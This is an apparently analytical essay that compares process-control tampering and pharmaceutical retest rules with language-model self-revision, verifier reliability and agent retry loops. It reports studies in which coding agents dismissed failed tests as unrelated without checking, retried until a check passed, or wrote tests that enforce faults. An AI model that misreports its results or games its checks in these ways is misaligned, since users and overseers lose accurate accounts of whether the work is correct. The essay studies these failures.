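An invented example shows how much the premise matters. Suppose routine scatter has a variance of 1 and, in one version of the process, the average also drifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 per item. The table gives the variance around the target under three policies.

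| Policy | Stable process | Drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| Never adjust | 1.00 | 10 after 100 items, and still growing |
| Correct a quarter of each miss | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Correct the whole of each miss (rule 2) | 2.00 | 2.09 |

Rule 2 is the worst policy for the stable process, but for the drifting one it is far better than doing nothing. A partial correction is better still, because only part of each miss comes from drift. It is also reasonable when nobody knows whether the process is drifting, because it does little harm if the process is stable.

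*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a drifting process at General Electric, where reactors made a polymer in batches and operators controlled its viscosity by changing the amount of catalyst. Each batch affected the next because some material always stayed in the reactor and the plant reused its solvents.

The plant's rule of thumb was that an extra gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units, but Vander Wiel and colleagues settled on an estimate of 1.5. If a batch was 3 units too low, an operator using the rule of thumb would add four gallons, and all else being equal the next batch would be 3 units too high. Misjudging the effect of an adjustment can therefore cause the swings of rule 3 even in a process that needs adjustment.

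A control chart can help distinguish a stable process from a drifting one, as long as people don't adjust the process while they collect the data. Results from a stable process scatter on both sides of the centre line without a pattern. A drifting process produces long runs on one side and eventually points outside the limits. A single point outside the limits is a reason to investigate, not to start making regular adjustments.

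A chart of a process that someone is already adjusting can mislead. Singer and Ben-Gal, in *The Funnel Experiment*, point out that even simple feedback rules break the assumption of independence behind ordinary control charts. Under rule 2, neighbouring results have a correlation of −0.5, so they tend to zigzag. The extra variance also widens the control limits, so the points stay near the centre line and the chart looks reassuring. If the adjustments can't be stopped, it may be possible to subtract their estimated effect. Vander Wiel and colleagues did this to plot what the viscosity would have been with a constant 50 gallons of catalyst.

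They recommend combining the two methods, using adjustments to offset predictable drift and a control chart of the adjusted process to reveal unexpected causes. MacGregor had a similar reservation about his own side's methods. Vander Wiel and colleagues quote his 1988 remark that automatic adjustments might be "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level".

### A two-rate model of repeated revision

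A simple model shows when repeated revision by a language model does more harm than good. Suppose a right answer stays right with probability *a*, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the answers is right before a round of revision, the share afterwards is:

*p′* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Suppose revision keeps 95% of right answers right (*a* = 0.95) and corrects 10% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.10). If 80 of 100 answers are right at first, revision on average makes four of them wrong and corrects two of the other 20, so accuracy falls to 78%. If only 50 are right at first, it makes 2.5 of them wrong and corrects five of the others, so accuracy rises to 52.5%.

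Accuracy stops changing when *p′* equals *p*, which happens at:

*p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

Here the limit is 0.10/0.15, or about 67%. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by *a* − *b*, or 0.85. After five rounds, the answers that started at 80% accuracy have fallen to 72.6%, and those that started at 50% have risen to 59.3%. The starting accuracy determines whether revision helps, but it doesn't affect where accuracy ends up. The limit is also the break-even point from the earlier discussion of rereading, expressed as a share of right answers instead of wrong ones.

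Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula, calling *a* the confidence level and *b* the critique score. To test it, they estimated both from a single round of revision, predicted the next few rounds, and compared the predictions with the results over five rounds. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination.

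The predicted and actual curves were close, although Yang and colleagues compared them on graphs and did not report a measure of the error. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged on the same value each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on school mathematics problems, the limit was below the model's starting accuracy, and accuracy fell towards it.

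The experiment suited the formula in one respect, because the model received only its latest answer in each round, so earlier rounds could not affect the result. An agent that keeps its whole history might behave differently.

The formula also treats *b* as constant, although some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 20% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. In the first round *b* is 10%, but a growing share of the remaining wrong answers can't be repaired, so *b* falls and a limit calculated from the first round is too high. Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B, so this may not matter much over a few rounds.

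Other researchers have used the same model to argue for long loops. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses it to predict and bound the accuracy of repeated revision. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) argues that if a language model is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, enough rounds will leave most answers right. This is correct, but "most" only means more than half, so revision can still lower accuracy. In the example above, the language model repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones in each round, and accuracy falls from 80% towards 67%.

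*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* also proposes running several loops and taking the most common final answer. This can work even if most loops end on a wrong answer, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. It would probably fail on questions like those about Colombian law, where models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Anyone building a loop can estimate the two rates from answers already known to be right or wrong, but a small sample gives imprecise estimates. If a model gets 80 of 100 trial questions right and repairs two of the 20 it got wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about 1% to 32%. Even if *a* is known to be 0.95, the limit could be anywhere from about 19% to 86%.

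### Studies that stopped at the right answer

If revision stops as soon as an answer is right, right answers never change, so *a* in the two-rate formula is 1 and accuracy approaches 100%. With *b* still at 0.10, accuracy that started at 80% would reach 88.2% after five rounds instead of falling to 72.6%. The experimenter would be deciding which answers were right, so the gain would not mean the model had become better at judging its own answers.

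Huang and colleagues found this problem in two early studies of self-correction, including the one that introduced Reflexion. Both studies checked each answer against the known right one to decide whether the model should try again. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2023, then removed the known answers so the model had to decide for itself. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

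| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping at the right answer | Two revisions without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The third column counts wrong answers that were corrected, but it cannot include right answers that were made wrong. On a multiple-choice test, even a program that guessed at random would eventually reach 100% if it could keep guessing until it was right.

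Huang and colleagues also argued that, because self-correction uses several responses per question, it should be compared with methods that use the same number. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of one model reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also criticized the use of poor first prompts. In a writing task from the Self-Refine study, the instructions for giving feedback explained the task better than the original prompt did. In one comparison, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, partly because the model received the fuller instructions only at the feedback stage. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

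These results are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of what models can do. The GPT-4 figures are also imprecise because they come from 200 questions per test. The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, since it asked the model to find problems with its answer when several wrong options looked plausible. The criticisms of method hold up better, because any study that stops the correction loop once the answer is right will overstate self-correction, however good the model is.

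### Which tasks gain from revision

The 2026 study by Stav and colleagues avoided the first of these problems because its models revised every answer once without outside information. Its published results can be used to calculate *a* and *b* for newer models. The table covers three kinds of task: SAT problems, where an answer must meet a list of conditions; multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks; and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The last column assumes that both rates stay the same over many rounds, which the study did not test.

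| Task and model | First accuracy | Right answers kept (*a*) | Wrong answers repaired (*b*) | Accuracy after one revision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 100% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 99% | 68% | 92.7% | 99% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 62% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
| BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 92% | 11% | 42.8% | 58% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 97% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |
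| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 23% | 12% | 13.5% | 14% |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 37% | 17% | 20.0% | 22% |

On BBEH, Claude Haiku corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than DeepSeek did, but only DeepSeek's accuracy improved, because it kept 92% of its right answers while Claude Haiku kept only 62%.

In the HLE rows, where models had little basis for choosing, Claude Haiku abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers. If *a* and *b* were equal, the revised answer would be right equally often whether the first one was right or wrong, as if the model had just answered again. Claude Haiku's rates of 23% and 12% were not far from equal, and its gain of 2.5 percentage points was not statistically significant.

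Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH task can be checked and how much reasoning the task needs. Tasks with higher ratings gained more from revision, with a correlation of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, gained little or lost accuracy. Because the ratings came from models, the exact correlations are less reliable than the general pattern, which agrees with the SAT results.

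Reconsidering an answer can still help on a task without a single right answer. In the word game Codenames, four of the five models scored higher on average when they reconsidered their clues, and two of those gains were statistically significant. The exception was Claude Haiku, whose poor result was described earlier.

In longer loops, the output can drift from the task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12 turns of revision with four models on 50 problems in each of programming, mathematics and scientific ideas. From the second turn, each model received only its previous output and an instruction such as "improve it", without the original task.

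The programming results resemble rule 4 of the funnel experiment, in which each result becomes the next target. When told to make the code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of problems at the first turn. The pass rates of the strongest models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, the code also grew, in Claude's case to more than 40 times its original length. The tests still measured the original requirements, which the models could no longer read, so these results probably reflect the loss of the specification more than self-correction in general. An agent that can still read the user's request should do better.

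The mathematics results were the opposite. Averaged across instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over 12 turns, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail at each step worked best, raising Llama's accuracy to 82%. Javaji and colleagues conclude that late turns can be valuable in mathematics.

It would be remarkable for such a small model to solve 82% of these problems, which came from the harder part of an olympiad collection. Another language model marked the work, and it had the right answers but read all 12 turns together. The result should be confirmed with stricter marking before anyone designs a loop around it.

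### How reasoning models use reflection

Reasoning models can reconsider their work before answering, without a separate request to revise. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this by planting errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from there. In a second version, every model continued partial solutions that a different model had written. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that four of the seven models solved.

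| Model | No planted error | Error in its own partial solution | Error in another model's partial solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recovered from almost all the errors. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, recovered from many. In one solution it used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then corrected this to the 1.2 given in the problem. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did much worse when continuing another model's text. Silver and colleagues suggest that its checking depended on the style of the preceding text.

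Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Many planted errors contradict the problem statement, so the model can find them by rereading it.

Models correct natural errors less often once they have reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point where a model reached a possible answer and checked whether the reflection after it led to a different one. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

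Reflection after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so the models corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong. In many of the cases where they kept their first answer, it was already right. However, they reflected more on the easier problems than on the harder ones, where reflection was most needed.

These findings are compatible with DeepSeek R1's strong recovery, because Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a first answer, whereas the mistake in the planted-error experiment came early in the solution. Reasoning models may do most of their useful correction before they first reach an answer. If so, another review at the end will add little unless it brings in new information.

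Training a model on examples of reflection seems to improve its first answers much more than its ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that stopped after the first possible answer and others on solutions that continued to the sixth. The longer examples raised final accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points.

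Even when a model's reasoning is right, its final answer may not follow it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, separates two ways correction can fail after a model detects a conflict. The model may not find a better answer, or it may find one and not adopt it.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) documents a related failure under adversarial pressure. When Qwen3-32B first gave up a right answer, its written reasoning still supported that answer in about half of cases on three question sets with different subjects and formats. The share was only 32% on GSM8K, where the answer is usually the last step of the calculation. A loop could therefore compare a revised answer with the conclusion of the reasoning and reject it if the reasoning does not support it.

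### Where the funnel comparison breaks down

Unnecessary changes cause harm both in the funnel experiment and in a model's revisions, but for almost opposite reasons. The person moving the funnel knows exactly how far the marble missed, but can't use this to improve the next roll, which is independent of the last. A model rereading its answer usually doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and knowing would help a great deal. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, revision made models less accurate when they lacked this information and more accurate when they had it.

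The funnel rules also leave the marble where it landed and change the setting for the next drop, whereas revision changes the same piece of work and is closer to what factories call rework. Rechecking a wrong answer can often reveal the cause, such as a condition the answer fails to meet, but nothing about the last marble helps to predict the next roll. This is why revision can be so effective on SAT problems even though Deming advises leaving a stable process alone.

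Changing an agent's standing instructions after every failure is a closer parallel to tampering. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its tasks for many small, unrelated reasons, and its user adds a new rule each time. Each rule affects all later tasks, although one failure provides little information about them. None of these experiments tested whether this makes agents less reliable, so Deming's warning applies here only by analogy. A new rule is reasonable if several failures share a specific cause, such as pushing code to the wrong repository.

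## Setting rules for retests and repeated attempts

Correct work can fail a check because the checker made a mistake. Checking again can therefore be reasonable, but it also gives bad work another chance to pass. In the drug industry, "testing into compliance" means repeating a test until it passes and disregarding the failures. A court case in the 1990s produced detailed rules for distinguishing this from a legitimate retest.

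### The Barr Laboratories case

In 1992 the US government sued the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One dispute in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, was over whether one failed test is enough to fail a batch. The government argued that a batch fails if a single result falls outside the specification and nobody can show that the result is invalid. Barr argued that it fails only if further tests confirm the first result.

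The court rejected the government's approach as "extreme", since one bad tablet in a million would be enough to fail a batch. It also rejected Barr's procedure for chemical tests that failed for no known reason. Under that procedure, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. With a lower limit of 90, Barr would release a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91.

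Under the ruling, the reason for a failure determines what a retest can prove:

- If the laboratory made an error, such as a wrong calculation, the retest replaces the first result.
- If a worker, a machine or the manufacturing process caused the failure, the first result is genuine, and "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality".
- If nobody can find the cause, the company needs more retests and has to weigh all the results against the product's history.

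The analyst and a supervisor have to review the procedure, the calculations, the instrument and the notebook before anyone retests. The company must also decide in advance when testing will end, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then.

The court applied these rules to individual batches. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets had a codeine result of 64.8, below the minimum of 75. Barr tested 50 more tablets, and all passed. The court still ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and there was no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. The test was meant to find differences between tablets, so good results from other tablets did not contradict the bad one. But the court let Barr keep a batch of hydroxyzine capsules on the market after the company showed that analysts had not followed the protocol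 in the tests that failed.

### What the FDA's guidance permits

Five months after the ruling, the FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) recommended it to inspectors as an "excellent guide", while noting that it was not binding precedent. The agency's current advice is in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which is also non-binding and covers chemical tests. It has four main rules:

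1. The laboratory investigates every failure. It can discard a result only if it documents an event that can reasonably explain it.
2. A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests in advance, and nobody changes that number because of the results.
3. The plan should often have a second analyst do retests, and this person should be at least as experienced as the first.
4. The laboratory reports every result, and the people deciding whether to release the batch consider the failures along with the passes.

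The guidance illustrates these rules with a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. In one case, the first result is 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average of 90% is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is too weak. In another, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. The average hides the problem in both cases, so the FDA recommends judging the individual results.

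In a third case, a company might release a batch despite a failing result. The first result is 89.5%, but seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. A full investigation finds no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The company might conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's quality.

The scatter shows how the first and third cases differ. The seven retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first result is almost 90 standard deviations below their average. Something must have gone wrong with that test, even if nobody knows what. For 89, 90 and 91, the standard deviation is 1 and the average is exactly on the limit, so the true value could easily be below it. The guidance does not let a laboratory discard a chemical result on this kind of calculation alone, so the third case also depends on the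 full investigation.

*A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007) criticises the duty to investigate first. If a company sets its limits two standard deviations from the average, about 5% of results from good batches will fail by chance, and a retest is the obvious way to identify them. The article argues that compulsory investigations encourage laboratories to blame "laboratory error" so they can close the case. This objection is strong when the limits are that tight, but it doesn't apply to the 89.5% case, where the scatter is so small that a good batch would almost never fail by chance.

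According to the article, the judge also said that seven passes are needed to outweigh one failure, and some companies adopted a "seven replicate rule". The opinion is more tentative. In a footnote, the judge rejects three passes in four tests, or five in six, but accepts "possibly 7 of 8". No single number suits every test, because the right one depends on how often the checker is wrong and whether it repeats its mistakes.

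### The arithmetic of retesting

The checker from the earlier example catches 80% of defective items and flags 5% of good ones, so a defective item passes one test with probability 0.2 and a good item with probability 0.95. Suppose the checker tests each item five times and its mistakes are independent.

Suppose each item is tested five times independently, and each test passes a defective item with probability 0.2 and a good item with probability 0.95. If one pass is enough, a defective item gets through with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If all five tests must pass, a defective item gets through with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But a good item then passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the stricter rule rejects almost a quarter of the good items.

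Both results change if the checker tends to repeat its mistakes. At the extreme, it gives the same verdict all five times, and retesting has no effect. For a case in between, suppose the checker always passes the same 10% of defects and passes each of the others one time in nine, so it still misses 20% of defects on average. Suppose it also always flags the same 2.5% of good items and flags the others often enough to keep the average at 5%.

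| Item and rule | Independent mistakes | Some blind spots | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, one pass in five is enough | 67% pass | 50% pass | 20% pass |
| Defective, at least three must pass | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Defective, all five must pass | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| Good, one pass in five is enough | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Good, at least three must pass | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95% |
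| Good, all five must pass | 77% | 86% | 95% |

When the checker has blind spots, requiring five passes lets through about 300 times as many defects as we would expect if the tests were independent. More tests would hardly help, because almost all the remaining defects are ones the checker never catches. At that point, a majority vote stops nearly as many defects and rejects far fewer good items.

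Language-model checkers are likely to have this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of checking with imperfect verifiers, treats repeated checks of the same answer as dependent and shows that a majority vote can do worse than a single check. For example, if a model approves a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five checks will approve it 68% of the time.

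### Agents that retry until something passes

An agent can retry by checking the same work again or by producing new work and checking that.

Repeating a check is reasonable if it did not run properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording a timeout or similar fault as "indeterminate" and retrying the check without rejecting the work. The record should show that the work and the check stayed the same and only the surrounding environment differed. If the check always gives the same result for the same files, repeating it in the hope of a pass is "score-shopping". A system that retries until the work passes, and does not record the failures, will accept some work by fluke.

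This is close to the court's distinction between a laboratory error and a genuine failure. A software test usually has little random variation, so it makes sense to investigate a failure before rerunning the test. A model judge can change its verdict on the same work, so the BioPharm International objection applies more strongly there, and a fixed number of repeat checks may be a sensible first step.

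Coding agents often dismiss failures without investigating. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in stages and graded each stage with tests that the agents could not see. In 367 stages, the agent's last test of its own work failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had checked this claim by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of the 321. Some of the dismissals may have been right, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failed test passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

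When an agent makes a new attempt each time, the result depends on how often it gets the task right. Let *g* be the probability that an attempt is right, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the checker passes right and wrong attempts. If the agent keeps trying until one attempt passes, the probability that the accepted attempt is wrong is:

(1 − *g*)*b* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

With the same checker as before (*a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2), the probability that an approved attempt is wrong is 17% if half of the attempts are right, 65% if one in ten is, and 100% if the agent cannot do the task at all. An agent with no limit on its attempts will eventually get approval even for an impossible task, with a probability of 67% within five attempts and 89% within ten. A limit on attempts, like the FDA's limit on retests, lets the loop end in failure.

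*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) extends the formula to several checks per attempt. If one attempt in ten is right, requiring each to pass five independent checks instead of one lowers the probability that an accepted attempt is wrong from 65% to 0.4%. The agent then needs about 13 attempts to get one accepted, up from about four. If the checker has the blind spots from the table, however, five checks lower the probability only to 51%.

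The choice of checker can matter more than the number of retries. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether agents had completed tasks on websites. A language model judging each outcome accepted 31.7% of the failures and 98.6% of the successes. A checking program written by a model accepted only 3.5% of the failures, but also only 77.8% of the successes. If an agent failed five times and the checker's mistakes were independent, the model judge would have an 85% chance of approving at least one failure, and the program a 16% chance. The true figures would be somewhat lower if failures were easier to spot on some tasks than on others.

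Wrong approvals also occur in working retry loops. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models, Ornith and Gemma, attempted 72 tasks and stopped retrying once their work passed a set of public tests. Of the accepted answers, 25 of Ornith's 69 (36%) and 11 of Gemma's 62 (18%) then failed a separate set of final tests. Among answers accepted at the first attempt, 17 of Ornith's 54 and 9 of Gemma's 49 were wrong, which leaves 8 wrong answers among Ornith's 15 later acceptances and 2 among Gemma's 13. Ornith's results fit the formula, since tasks that need retries tend to be harder, but these numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

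### When agents write the tests for their own code

An agent that writes its own tests can pass wrong code without any retries if the tests contain the same mistake as the code. In the FeatureArc experiment, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of these passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. About 77% of the correct work and 70% of the incorrect work therefore passed the agent's own tests, so the result is of little use in telling them apart.

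More thorough tests helped only a little. When the agent's tests covered every requirement, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A test can check the right feature but expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the code was wrong. In 34, a specification stated the correct behaviour, and in the other 26, the agent could have worked it out from the specifications or the existing code.

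Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when later work depends on these approvals. Ten agents worked through 280 chains of 20 software requests, with each request starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents submitted their work when their own tests passed, but these tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

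In another version of the experiment, when the agent's work on a request failed verification, the agent received a message saying so and had one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of completed chains to 59%, but the share in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. The message came from the hidden tests and appeared only after real failures, so the gain reflects the value of a reliable outside check with one retry, not of the agents' own judgment. When the agents judged finished code themselves, they were right only 53% of the time.

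Some test-writing systems come closer to testing into compliance because they change the test until the code passes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) examined this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects. They planted faults that each project's existing tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. The model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed and covered the relevant lines.

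Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. One planted fault in SciPy, a scientific library, made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Existing systems of this kind keep only tests that pass on the code being tested, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed the faults.

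Fault-enforcing tests can also last a long time. Between 83% and 91% still enforced their faults at the end of the project history Charoosaei and colleagues studied. Anyone who later corrects such a fault will see a test fail and may think the correction is wrong. These percentages may not apply to an agent working from a clear request, because the study used artificial faults and a small model that saw the code but no separate statement of what the code should do.

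Agent-written tests can still be good at detecting later changes. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by three coding agents with tests by people, using small changes deliberately made to the code. The agents' tests caught 65% of the changes on average, ranging from 55% for Codex to 75% for Claude, and the human tests caught 57%. This method treats the original code as correct, so a test that enforces an existing fault could score well because it would fail if the faulty behaviour changed.

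It is less clear whether writing tests helps an agent solve its current task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at repairing real software problems. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files by default and wrote them on most tasks when told to, but it solved 359 of 500 problems either way. With the instruction, it solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer problems when told not to write tests, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test files contained far more print commands than checks that could fail, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see what the code was doing.

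Tests are more likely to expose a misunderstanding if the expected results come from the request rather than the code. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models the written requirements behind ten real bugs, without showing them the code. The expected results they produced matched the requirements more closely than the software's behaviour, but accuracy varied widely between bugs and models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports that tests detected more faults when written from a specification, but still needed human review to be reliable. It would make sense to have a separate session write the tests from the user's request before it sees any code. The FeatureArc results suggest that someone should still check the expected results, because agents often misread explicit specifications.

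### The Olympiad pipeline

The most favourable case for repeated self-checking comes from mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students, and each answer must be a complete proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a single language model to solve the problems and check its own solutions:

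1. The model writes a solution. If it can't find a complete proof, its instructions are to present only the parts it can prove.
2. The model reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Using a different prompt, the model checks the solution and writes a report of any errors.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
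6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. It rejects one if serious errors keep appearing.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). In a separate evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. In that evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one for human grading.

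This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, so the pipeline may have used much more computation than the 32 attempts. Step 2 also gave Gemini more tokens for reasoning. It could use at most 32,768 per request and almost always used them all on its first solution, so some of the improvement probably came from continuing unfinished work.

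The evidence from a second competition is stronger because the contest took place after the code's release, so Huang and Yang could not have tuned their method to its problems. MathArena ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it, which correspond to third and 92nd place in a contest with 434 human participants. However, this evaluation also compares only the whole pipeline with the model alone.

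Several features probably made the checks more informative than a general request to look again. As with the SAT problems, the checker could examine the work piece by piece. Under the checking prompt, the model had to look for errors without fixing them and fail a right answer if the reasoning was faulty. For each fault, it had to quote the passage and classify the fault as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the proof is incomplete. It skipped any steps that depended on a critical error, but after a gap it assumed the conclusion was true and checked the rest. The next revision therefore started with specific faults to address.

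The pipeline also reduces the main drawback of requiring five passes, which is that good items get rejected. In the earlier arithmetic, almost a quarter of good items failed at least one test and were rejected. In the pipeline, a good proof that fails a check goes back for review and revision, so a false alarm need not lead to rejection. However, an unnecessary revision can introduce an error.

The five checks are probably far from independent. The same model wrote the proof and made every check, and for Gemini and Grok-4, Huang and Yang set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to just 0.1. They observed that the checker seldom missed critical errors and thought a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss, but they did not measure its error rates. If it missed 20% of false proofs on a single check, between 0.03% and 20% of them could have passed all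 five, depending on how often it repeated its mistakes. Running the checker five times on each of a set of proofs with known errors would give a much better estimate.

Later systems changed both the checker and the loop. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), DeepSeekMath-V2 used one model trained to check proofs and another trained to check the checker. Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, generated many solutions in parallel, scored them and combined the results, without revising them in response to feedback. A model that checks its own proofs can therefore get strong results without repeated correction.

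## Making a failed check stop the work and change the process

The Olympiad pipeline gives up on a solution if serious errors keep appearing, but failed checks elsewhere often have no consequence. In the FeatureArc experiment, agents whose last test failed usually called the failure irrelevant and handed in the work.

When a check fails, someone has to stop the faulty item before anyone uses it or builds on it, and someone has to remove the cause so that the fault doesn't come back. A worker who finds a spring left in the dish and installs it has fixed that unit, but if springs keep turning up in the dish, someone still has to find out why.

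### How Toyota stops the line

Toyota's name for stopping work when a defect appears is *jidoka*, often translated as "automation with a human touch". The idea goes back to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. The looms stopped by themselves when a thread broke instead of continuing to weave faulty cloth, so one weaver could look after many of them.

On an assembly line, the workers do the detecting:

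1. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a signal for that workstation.
2. A team leader comes to help while the line keeps moving.
3. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, they cancel the signal. If not, the line stops.
4. Once the car is safe to move on, the team looks for the cause, traditionally by asking "why?" several times in a row.

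Because most pulls never stop the line, a false alarm costs little, and workers can afford to signal when they are unsure.

A check needs the authority to stop the work, because a warning that is ignored prevents no defects. If a checker catches a share *c* of the defects, and a share *s* of its warnings stop the work, the check blocks only *c* × *s* of the defects. If it catches 80% of defects and one warning in four stops the work, the check blocks 20%. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase that only to 25%.

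Formal authority may not be enough either. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) quotes a supervisor at a car company whose team leaders kept running lines that produced 20% waste. When told to stop and fix the problem, they would answer, "I can't hit my pack count without running like crazy."

### Agents that report a failed check and carry on

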